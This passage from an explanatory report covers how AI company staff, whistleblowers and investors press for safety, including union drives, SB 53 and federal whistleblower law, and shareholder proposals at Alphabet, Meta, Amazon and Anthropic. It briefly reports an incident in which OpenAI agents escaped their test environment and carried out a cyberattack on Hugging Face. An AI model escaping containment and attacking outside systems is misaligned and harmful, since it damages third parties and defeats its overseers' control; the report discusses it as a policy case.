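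Google declined to recognise the unions on May 20, but agreed to talks through a public mediation service. The two sides had 20 working days for the talks and could agree to extend them. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

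By December 1, the staff expected a vote soon. Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200 employees. The organisers need a majority of the votes cast, and hope that over half of the office will vote.

Union recognition would be a first for a leading AI lab, but might not give staff a say over safety. The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing. DeepMind's lawyers argue that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The unions themselves ask for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. British law normally guarantees bargaining over those topics when it forces an employer to recognise a union. Bargaining over anything else would require Google's agreement.

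The union could still be useful to workers who care about safety. Through it they could organise without management's approval and get some help if a manager punished them for objecting. Members could also ask for a right to refuse unsafe work in return for giving way on pay. DeepMind's staff are well paid, so some might gladly accept that.

A new legal right is helping unions recruit elsewhere. Since October 30, British unions have had the right to enter workplaces, and an employer that keeps refusing them can be fined up to £500,000. Days later, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, where more than 7,000 people work. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had signed a similar agreement in September covering about 5,000 staff. Prospect still has to persuade enough of these workers to join before it can seek recognition.

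Unionisation is less advanced at American developers. Alphabet Workers Union organises Google staff in the United States, but only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, Steinhorn notes. A DeepMind employee told her that some people at Anthropic were becoming interested in organising, which is weak evidence of a union drive there.

### What weakens staff pressure

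Many AI workers own shares or share options in their employer. Suppose an engineer holds $4 million in shares, and a six-month delay to a new model would reduce the company's value by 10%. The engineer risks losing $400,000 by supporting the delay. Resigning may also mean giving up shares the company has promised but not yet handed over. But an engineer who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to quit.

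Scarcity protects researchers, but not all of their colleagues. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to Google's chief executive, asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Meta had recently laid off 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. Workers who fear losing their jobs will hesitate to sign a letter about safety. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before the company can claim that AI could replace researchers too.

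Dismissals can also discourage the people who remain. In October, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI disputed their dismissals in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Even if OpenAI had good reasons for each dismissal, its other staff may not know them. In an earlier letter, known as "Right to Warn", employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for protection against retaliation.

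Resignations gradually remove the people most likely to press for change. Liguori was part of the union effort before she left, so the organisers lost a committed colleague just as they were trying to win a majority. Anthropic lost the head of a safety team when Sharma left. If the most worried staff keep leaving, the next petition will get fewer signatures, and managers may wrongly conclude that concern has faded. A researcher thinking of resigning could first join colleagues in asking for a specific change by a fixed date, and leave only if management refuses.

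Contractors and data workers have the least protection. Many of the people who rate a model's answers or write its training examples are employed by outside firms, often on short contracts. They may be the first to notice that a model gives dangerous advice, but a developer can end its agreement with their employer without formally dismissing anyone. They seldom own shares in the developer or know its executives, and they couldn't sign "Pacing the Frontier" as employees of a frontier AI company. Permanent staff could ask that any promise not to punish people who raise safety concerns also cover everyone who works on the model through a contractor.

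## Whistleblowing and its legal protection

Outsiders learn from an open letter that people inside an AI company are worried, but seldom what those people have seen. A *whistleblower* gives that information, such as a test result that management left out of a published report, to somebody who might act on it. A regulator can do more with one such document than with many signatures. Disclosing the document is also riskier than signing a letter, because it usually belongs to the company.

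### Where a disclosure can go

Suppose an engineer finds that a model failed a safety test her employer publicly said it passed. She will probably report this inside the company first, to her manager, to the safety team or through an anonymous reporting line. Management can then easily correct the statement, but it can also ignore her.

She can instead go to an authority, such as California's Attorney General, who may be able to investigate. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity when they disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, the immunity applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

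A news story can embarrass a company into acting within days, but employees have the least legal protection when they talk to a reporter. One good reason is that a leak about how to get weapons advice from a model would help criminals as well as reporters. LawAI also points out that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them.

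### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, even using publicly known facts. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. According to the San Francisco Public Press, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told a Senate committee that people who signed also couldn't tell anyone they had. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). When the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them from future contracts.

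That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not illegal yet. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and stop withholding equity to punish it;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts;
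- let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. By then it had dropped the exit clause, and it later published its whistleblowing policy. The demand about publishing confidential information is much harder for a company to accept, and lawmakers in California and Washington have also been reluctant to impose it.

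### What SB 53 protects

Before SB 53, California law already protected employees who reported violations of the law to the government or to someone in authority at their company. SB 53 turned some of AI companies' promises into legal duties, so this protection now also covers employees who report that their company broke those promises. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

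The new duties are probably the more useful change. Any employee can now report that a large developer lied about catastrophic risk, hid a serious incident or broke its own published safety framework. If the company promised a test in that framework and skipped it, every engineer who knows can report it with legal protection. This gives stakeholders another reason to get commitments written into the framework that SB 53 requires rather than into a separate voluntary policy.

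Protection for reporting dangers that break no law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives it only to "covered employees", meaning people whose job is to judge or deal with the risk of what the law calls critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this definition could be read broadly to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly to include only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading applies. The definition excludes contractors and outside evaluators.

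Some employees may not know whether the law covers their employer. It applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies often keep secret how many they used. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. There are probably more now.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. As in the rest of SB 53, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A fall in share value doesn't count as damage. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a person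 directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, a warning about it falls outside this definition, however large the attack.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how high the threshold is. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and carried out a cyberattack, a type of harm that fits the law well. But the break-in killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. A covered employee who had predicted the break-in exactly might have had no protection for reporting it, unless she reasonably feared something much worse or the company was also breaking a rule. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue for a lower threshold.

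Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show reports every quarter to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

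An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, to a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can issue a temporary order against the company while the case goes on, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

Putting this burden on the employer helps a great deal because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's rule helps only if the law covers the concern, and concerns about child safety would rarely reach the catastrophic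 threshold.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's publication rules. A company just large enough to count as a large developer earns $10,000 in under 11 minutes. LawAI expects that a lawsuit by the employee could deter retaliation better, since she could win damages. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is less confident, because the law doesn't specify back pay or compensation. The law also has no provision on companies taking back employees' equity, the threat that started the controversy at OpenAI.

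### The same concern from three people

In a hypothetical case, a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands. Management thinks a filter will prevent misuse and plans to release the model. Three people think the filter is too weak: a safety researcher who ran the tests, a sales engineer who saw the results while preparing a customer demonstration, and a self-employed tester whom the company hired for three months to attack the filter. Each wants to tell the Attorney General.

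If the release breaks no law, SB 53 protects the safety researcher but probably not the sales engineer, whose job has nothing to do with managing these risks. If the company fired him, he could argue that the firing violated public policy, a claim that California's courts developed separately from the whistleblower statutes. Luskin thinks this gives AI employees significant rights, but LawAI notes that even a lawyer often can't predict whether such a claim will succeed. The tester has almost no legal protection. The company can end her contract, and a nondisclosure agreement may forbid her to speak.

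Now suppose the company's published framework promises not to release such a model until outside experts have approved the filter, and none has. Releasing the model would violate SB 53, so the general whistleblower law protects the sales engineer as well as the researcher. The tester could now claim immunity for giving trade secrets to an official in confidence, but she could still lose the work. A court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company for years as an employee, though three months is unlikely to be enough.

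The sales engineer would be better protected in the company's New York office. New York's general law protects workers, including contractors, who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct causing it is legal. A serious danger to one person can be enough, as the law has no fifty-person threshold.

### The federal bill and European law

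The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R.3460 in the House) would bring the whole United States closer to New York's rule. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, among its sponsors.

| | California, with SB 53 | Proposed federal act | European Union |
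|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees; only covered employees for legal dangers | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Anyone with a work connection, including contractors and applicants; also relatives at risk of retaliation |
| Violations they can report | Any law, including SB 53 | Federal law only | EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
| Legal dangers they can report | Catastrophic risks only | Substantial and specific dangers to health, safety or national security | None as such |
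| Going public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Protected if authorities fail to act in time or danger is imminent |
| Remedies | Lawsuit, temporary court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation | Employer must justify the treatment; the rest varies by country |

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but identify several gaps. The bill protects people who report a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. No other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and a company could argue that almost any response was appropriate. Someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection, because the bill covers only violations of federal law. An employee of an independent evaluator would probably have no protection against the developer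 whose model she was testing, because she doesn't work for that developer. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to explicitly protect employees' equity and workers whose visas depend on their employer.

These definitions can decide most cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to the senators who wrote that protection, the Labor Department's narrow readings of it led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. In many of them, the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, but the change did not help people who had already lost their cases.

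Twenty-two groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of Grassley's bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, showed no progress between the bill's introduction and June 2026. That month Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Neither version appears to have become law. In October three House members introduced a much broader bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees.

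The EU protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive that its member countries have written into their own laws. Since August 2026 the directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It doesn't protect people who warn about dangers that break no law, but the AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Workers can report a failure to do so as a breach.

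The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in late 2025, and Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that Americans might use it if their own government has no experts to listen to them. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report, but if her American employer then fired her, she probably couldn't rely on the EU's whistleblower directive, because it works through the laws and courts of EU countries.

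### Companies' own whistleblowing policies

A company's whistleblowing policy can protect more people and more kinds of disclosure than the law requires. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has campaigned for developers to publish these policies. The Information reported that one company, which hasn't been named publicly, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

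OpenAI was the first leading developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, after the controversy over its exit agreements. Critics objected that reports went through its legal team, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. A company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, so an employee might reasonably hesitate to confide in them. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised policy on January 12. It is thirteen pages long, up from three, and has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns and a section on reporting outside the company. In a preliminary review, AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy of any frontier developer and found that it significantly or partially addressed 8 of 13 earlier recommendations.

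Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but has since published one. When it did so, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published only parts of theirs or nothing at all.

The most detailed comparison, from just before these changes, is the *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It gave Google an average score of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2, xAI 1.0, Alibaba 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. The highest score on any single item was 10, which OpenAI got for telling staff about outside channels. OpenAI got only 3 for the range of people its policy covered, where Google and Anthropic both got 10. Anthropic had described its unpublished policy in a survey for the institute, so the comparison relied partly on what companies chose to share.

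A company may not follow even a well-written policy when a report threatens a launch. Staff could therefore ask for yearly figures on how many reports the company received, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change. They could also ask for the policy to cover contractors and evaluators, and for every nondisclosure agreement to include a written exception for safety reports. These changes would give the tester in the example much of the missing protection without an act of Congress.

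### Whether SB 53 makes a difference

The harshest criticism of SB 53 is that it gives workers a false sense of protection. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and all employees, but the San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, removed most of them. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, later couldn't recall the details. A worker who had heard only that California protects AI whistleblowers might report a serious concern to an official, be fired, and then learn that the law didn't apply.

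Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, arguing that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to require confidential reporting but a weak reason to exclude contractors, who could use the same channels.

Some of the criticism goes too far. The statute protects reports of a foreseeable risk, so the *Public Press* is wrong to say that covered employees have no protection before harm occurs. Whistleblowers need only reasonable cause for their belief about how much damage a risk would do, although Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said they would need a crystal ball to prove it. Still, few people will feel confident estimating deaths from something that has never happened.

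Ganz and Koch are also critical of the law, but think it could improve how companies handle concerns internally. They cite research showing that companies improve their own reporting systems when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. SB 53 also brings concerns to directors every quarter, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress them. OpenAI published its revised policy less than two weeks after the law took effect, which fits this argument. But AIWI had been campaigning for such changes, and OpenAI still needed to repair its reputation, so the law may not be what prompted the revision.

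The effect of a whistleblower's report depends largely on what officials do with it. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, and the state's emergency services office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. In an AIWI survey of frontier AI employees, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch, who report the survey, give no sample size, and people who distrust officials may have been more likely to answer. They also report that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert.

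It isn't publicly known whether anyone used SB 53's new protections in 2026. The lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that nobody did, because reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests and a successful internal report may never leave the company. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized yearly figures on the reports reviewed. Even a small number would show that some employees trusted the channel enough to use it, but the figures won't include employees who had concerns and didn't report them.

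## Shareholder proposals and other pressure from investors

Shareholders own the company and, at most companies, elect its board, so management can't dismiss them as it can an employee who objects to a launch. In the United States, their best-known way to press management is the *shareholder proposal*, a request that one or more shareholders put to a vote of all shareholders at the annual meeting. Most proposals aren't binding, so a board may legally ignore even one that passes.

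Most shareholders invest to make money, and delaying a model usually costs them some. Investors were among those who pressed OpenAI to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023. Shareholders who want more caution therefore have to convince the others that carelessness would lose them money, or that some things matter more than returns.

### From filing to vote

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sets the procedure for shareholder proposals in its Rule 14a-8. A shareholder can file a proposal after holding $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The proposal and its supporting argument can total up to 500 words. Filers have to plan months ahead, as Amazon's deadline for its spring 2027 meeting, for example, is December 10, 2026.

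The company may offer the filer a concession in return for withdrawing the proposal. If they don't agree, the company normally prints the proposal in its *proxy statement*, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting. The statement usually includes the board's advice to vote against the proposal. Most shareholders vote in advance on a *proxy card*, which authorises people named by the company to cast their votes as instructed.

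A company can also exclude a proposal on certain grounds, for instance because it concerns ordinary business decisions that belong to management, or because shareholders recently rejected a similar one. To come back within three years, a proposal needs at least 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second time and 25% after that. Amazon used this rule in early 2026 against a proposal about its AI services for Israel and the US Department of Homeland Security. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* reports that a related proposal from the same religious investor won 16.8% in 2024.

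SEC staff used to give an opinion on whether a company had good grounds for excluding a shareholder proposal. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they stopped in November 2025, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown. Companies in general didn't exclude many more proposals as a result, partly because they feared lawsuits, but the change mattered a great deal at Amazon. Four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, compared with none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026.

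### Why a losing vote can matter

Directors also need shareholders' votes, and they are used to getting nearly all of them. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), a law firm's review of about 3,000 American companies, found that the average director won 95.4% of the vote. A fund that supported a proposal may vote against directors who ignore it. A director whose support falls to 75% will probably keep the seat but has to explain the result to colleagues. To avoid this, a board may give the filers part of what they want, especially if they ask only for a report.

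The best example of proposals changing companies is *proxy access*, the right of large shareholders to put their own candidates for the board on the company's ballot. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) reports that it spread from 6 companies to about 800. McRitchie files proposals himself, so he isn't neutral, but the figure comes from a study by SEC staff. However, proxy access is an easy case, because it places almost no burden on a company unless somebody uses it, and many of the proposals won majorities. No AI proposal that shareholders had voted on by mid-2026 had won a majority, so proxy access doesn't show how much a board will concede on AI when a proposal fails.

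### Support for AI proposals

Most AI proposals go to a few large technology companies. At three of them, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is a *proxy adviser*, a firm that large investors pay for advice on how to vote.

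Support for proposals that shareholders filed again in 2026 hardly changed. At Amazon, support for a report on how data centres affect the company's climate targets went from 20.1% to 18.4%. Support for a report on the risks of using improperly obtained training data went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. The latest fall in average support is therefore probably due more to new, unpopular proposals than to investors losing interest in AI risks. The reason for the much larger fall from 2024 to 2025 isn't clear from the published figures.

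One of the unpopular proposals was for the audit committee of Alphabet's board to formally oversee AI. Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the duties of two board committees in October 2025, according to the filers' statement in *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in a database run by PRI, an international network of investors. The filers noted that Microsoft and Cisco had each already given a board committee formal oversight of AI. The proposal won 3.7% of the vote. Since this is below 5%, Alphabet can exclude similar proposals for the next three years under the current rule.

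### How much founder control explains

Alphabet and Meta have *dual-class shares*, which give founders more votes per share than other investors. The founders' special shares carry ten votes each. At the time of the 2026 meetings, founders held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, though they owned less than 20% of either company's economic value.

Shareholders at both companies voted on whether to give every share one vote. The proposal won 31.2% at Alphabet and lost. But other shareholders held only 47.1% of the votes there, so even if all of them had agreed, the proposal would have failed. If the founders voted against it, its support among everyone else was

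31.2 ÷ 47.1 = 66%

The true figure is probably a little higher, because some small shareholders don't vote, so the founders' share of the votes cast is larger than 52.9%. The founders can't all have voted in favour, or the result would have been above 50%. The table shows the same calculation for other proposals from 2026.

| Proposal | Company | Official support | Implied support outside the founders |
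|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| One vote per share | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Report on AI training data | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on AI training data | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on data centres and climate | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Report on data centres and climate | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Audit committee to oversee AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

Amazon has a single class of shares, and its climate proposal won 18.4% of the vote, close to the adjusted figures for the other two companies. This suggests the adjustment is roughly right and that investors in all three companies have similar views on the subject.

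Founder control made it impossible to win equal voting rights at Alphabet and Meta. The audit committee proposal would have failed even without founder control, since about 92% of the votes not held by founders opposed it. Glass Lewis thinks investors don't like to override a board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. It adds that some may have worried about overloading audit committees, which already have many new risks to oversee. The training data proposal, filed by the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked only for a risk assessment, leaving the board free to decide how to respond.

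Proxy advisers' recommendations also affect the result, or at least predict it. Cooley found that proposals on social issues averaged 34% support when ISS, another large proxy adviser, backed them and 10% when it didn't. Cooley acknowledges that ISS may be backing proposals that investors would have liked anyway. Filers should still try to find out what would win an adviser's support before they settle on a text.

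Hardly any of these votes concern the dangers that safety frameworks address. The 2026 proposals that Zepralka and colleagues describe dealt with misinformation, privacy, energy, military uses and jobs, along with general questions of ethics and board oversight. Nobody knows how investors would vote on a proposal for Alphabet to report each year which of RAND's security levels protects the weights of its best models, and who checked. Investors would be requesting one fact that matters to the company's value, and the board couldn't easily reply that Alphabet already publishes it. Alphabet might try to exclude the proposal as ordinary business.

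### The 0.001% vote at Amazon

The lowest support in Glass Lewis' review is 0.001%, for a proposed council of workers and outside experts to advise Amazon on AI. Even very unpopular proposals usually win one or two percent. Amazon's shareholders had given 17.48% support to a policy of considering hourly workers as board candidates, according to PRI's *Hourly Associate on Board of Directors at AMAZON.COM, INC*.

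Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) contains the likely explanation. It lists four shareholder proposals to vote on, but not the AI council. According to a note near the end, a shareholder intended to present the council proposal at the meeting, and the people holding shareholders' proxies would use their discretion to vote against it. Anyone who returned the company's proxy card, as most large investors do, therefore couldn't use it to support the council, and Amazon's representatives could vote those shares against it. Only the few who voted at the meeting, or gave their proxy to somebody else, could have voted in favour.

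United for Respect Education Fund's *Memorandum in Support of the Floor Proposal* (2026) recounts that the fund, which campaigns for retail and warehouse workers, and 30 other shareholders had joined the religious investor's proposal on responsible AI. Because Amazon excluded that proposal, the fund had the council presented as a *floor proposal*, one that a shareholder raises at the meeting without a place on the company's card. The figure of 0.001% is therefore nearly useless as a measure of investors' views. It also lowers the 2026 average. If Glass Lewis counted ten AI proposals that year, leaving this one out would raise the average from 7.6% to about 8.4%.

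In April 2026, SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups urged Amazon shareholders to vote against four directors, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, for keeping proposals off the ballot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* reports that shareholders backed the board.

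### Microsoft's human rights proposal

Shareholders have given more support to proposals about particular customers who may be misusing AI. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, over 26% voted for a report on how well the company checks whether customers, such as armed forces, use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Shareholders will vote on the same request again on December 8, 2026. Microsoft couldn't have excluded it for lack of support, because the 2025 vote passed the 25% threshold.

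*Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, presents the filers' case. Microsoft's first review found no misuse of its technology by the Israeli military. After journalists reported otherwise, a second review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data about Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. The company published a summary in June 2026, which the filers say leaves out the methods, the specific findings and any remedy. They want to know why the first review missed what reporters found.

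The 56 filers hold more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million for the 60 who filed the year before, though this is still a tiny fraction of a company worth trillions. Microsoft's summary in June followed a vote in which a quarter of its shareholders asked for more. But the company had already promised to share its findings, and employees and rights groups had also been pressing it, so it is hard to give the vote much of the credit for the summary.

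The filers also say that at Palantir, which sells data software to armies and immigration authorities, 56% of votes not held by insiders supported an assessment of the company's effect on human rights. Both results fit Glass Lewis' explanation, because in both cases the filers could point to a documented failure and asked for an assessment, without telling the board how to organise itself. The Hugging Face break-in could give filers a similar example on safety. It happened after Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had held their 2026 meetings, so their investors have had no chance to vote on a proposal that refers to it.

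### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

That chance may not come, because the SEC proposed on September 16, 2026, to rescind the rule. The proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. The comment period closed on November 20, and McRitchie expects that a final decision could come before the 2027 meetings.

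The SEC mainly claims that Congress never gave it the power to make such a rule, since the underlying law covers what companies must disclose, and states decide what shareholders may vote on. It also cites cost, estimating that companies would save $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. Someone with $2,000 of shares can therefore cost the company's shareholders a total of $49,000, often for a proposal that almost nobody supports. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, wants better protection for investors whose money is spent on proposals that aren't meant to increase the company's value. Only about 7% of the proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority.

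McRitchie replies that the SEC counted the costs but put no dollar value on any benefit. Proposals can warn a company about a problem before it becomes expensive. He cites research in which companies' shares rose by 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. The cost is also negligible for the companies that matter most for AI. Alphabet planned to invest more than $75 billion in 2025, and $49,000 is less than a millionth of that. McRitchie also warns that boards can often change a company's bylaws without asking shareholders, so a board that dislikes proposals could make them very hard to file.

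The cost argument is much weaker for Alphabet than for a small company that gets three hopeless proposals a year. The SEC could deal with such proposals by raising the ownership and support thresholds. But if the legal argument is right, only Congress could preserve the rule, however useful it is.

The SEC also wants to give management more discretion to vote shareholders' shares on proposals that don't appear on its proxy card. Each shareholder could tick a box to prevent this, but management could treat silence as consent. Many more proposals could then end the way the one for an AI council at Amazon did. At Alphabet and Meta, founders decide the outcome in any case, but investors would lose a way to show what the other owners think. A vote with 66% support for equal voting is harder to dismiss than a letter from a few funds, even if the proposal can't pass.

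### Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic

Rule 14a-8 was no use against OpenAI or Anthropic in the 2026 season, because neither had shares on a stock exchange. An investor in a private company has to bargain for its rights before it hands over the money. It could ask for:

- a seat on the board, or the right to send an observer;
- copies of outside auditors' full reports;
- notice within a few days of any serious safety or security incident;
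- a veto over changes that weaken the company's safety framework.

Companies and investors usually keep such terms secret, so it is hard to know whether any investor has won them. An investor's bargaining position depends on how badly the company needs that investor's money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it could easily turn down a fund that insisted on a veto. But it will need much more money. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that it has agreed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If several large investors asked for the same safety terms together, they would be hard to replace, although each would be tempted to drop its conditions to get a bigger share.

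Even a large stake in an AI company doesn't guarantee control of it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed this arrangement. Microsoft's influence comes from contracts and computing power as much as from its shares. Microsoft's own shareholders could ask what safety conditions it attaches to any of these, and shareholders of Amazon and Alphabet could ask the same about those companies' stakes in Anthropic.

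OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document the SEC requires before a public sale.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares will get little control. The company plans five classes of common stock and will sell only one of them, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A single special share will give the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Each founder owns only about 2% of the company, so they will hold a majority of the votes with roughly 14% of the ownership. If the founders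 opposed a safety proposal that won two-thirds of all the other votes, its official result would be about 33%, similar to the result for equal voting at Alphabet.

In September, Dina (2026) reported in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* that Anthropic's founders would keep their control as long as at least three of them held a minimum stake. They would choose three directors, up from two. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission, would still choose most of the board. The trustees don't represent investors and could in principle insist on caution when it hurts profits, but Mowshowitz doubts they would. He reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which looks to him more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

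Whether founder control makes Anthropic safer depends on the founders. It protects them both from shareholders who want faster releases and from those who think the company is taking too many risks. Ordinary investors are more likely to want faster releases than an outside audit. The founders have warned about AI's dangers for years, but Mowshowitz notes that the filing describes the company's business plan as using AI to improve AI and claims that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors cannot outvote the founders if their judgement about that is wrong.

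A listing would still give outsiders some new means of pressure. A listed company has to publish regular accounts and disclose important risks, and investors can sue over false statements. Shareholder proposals will take longer. Someone who buys $25,000 of shares at the listing has to hold them for a year before filing a proposal, and Rule 14a-8 may no longer exist by then. Investors also tend to wait a while before filing proposals at newly listed companies. Of the companies that went public since 2016, Cooley found 26 that received proposals in 2026, and none of those had gone public after 2021.

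### Private talks, selling shares and lawsuits

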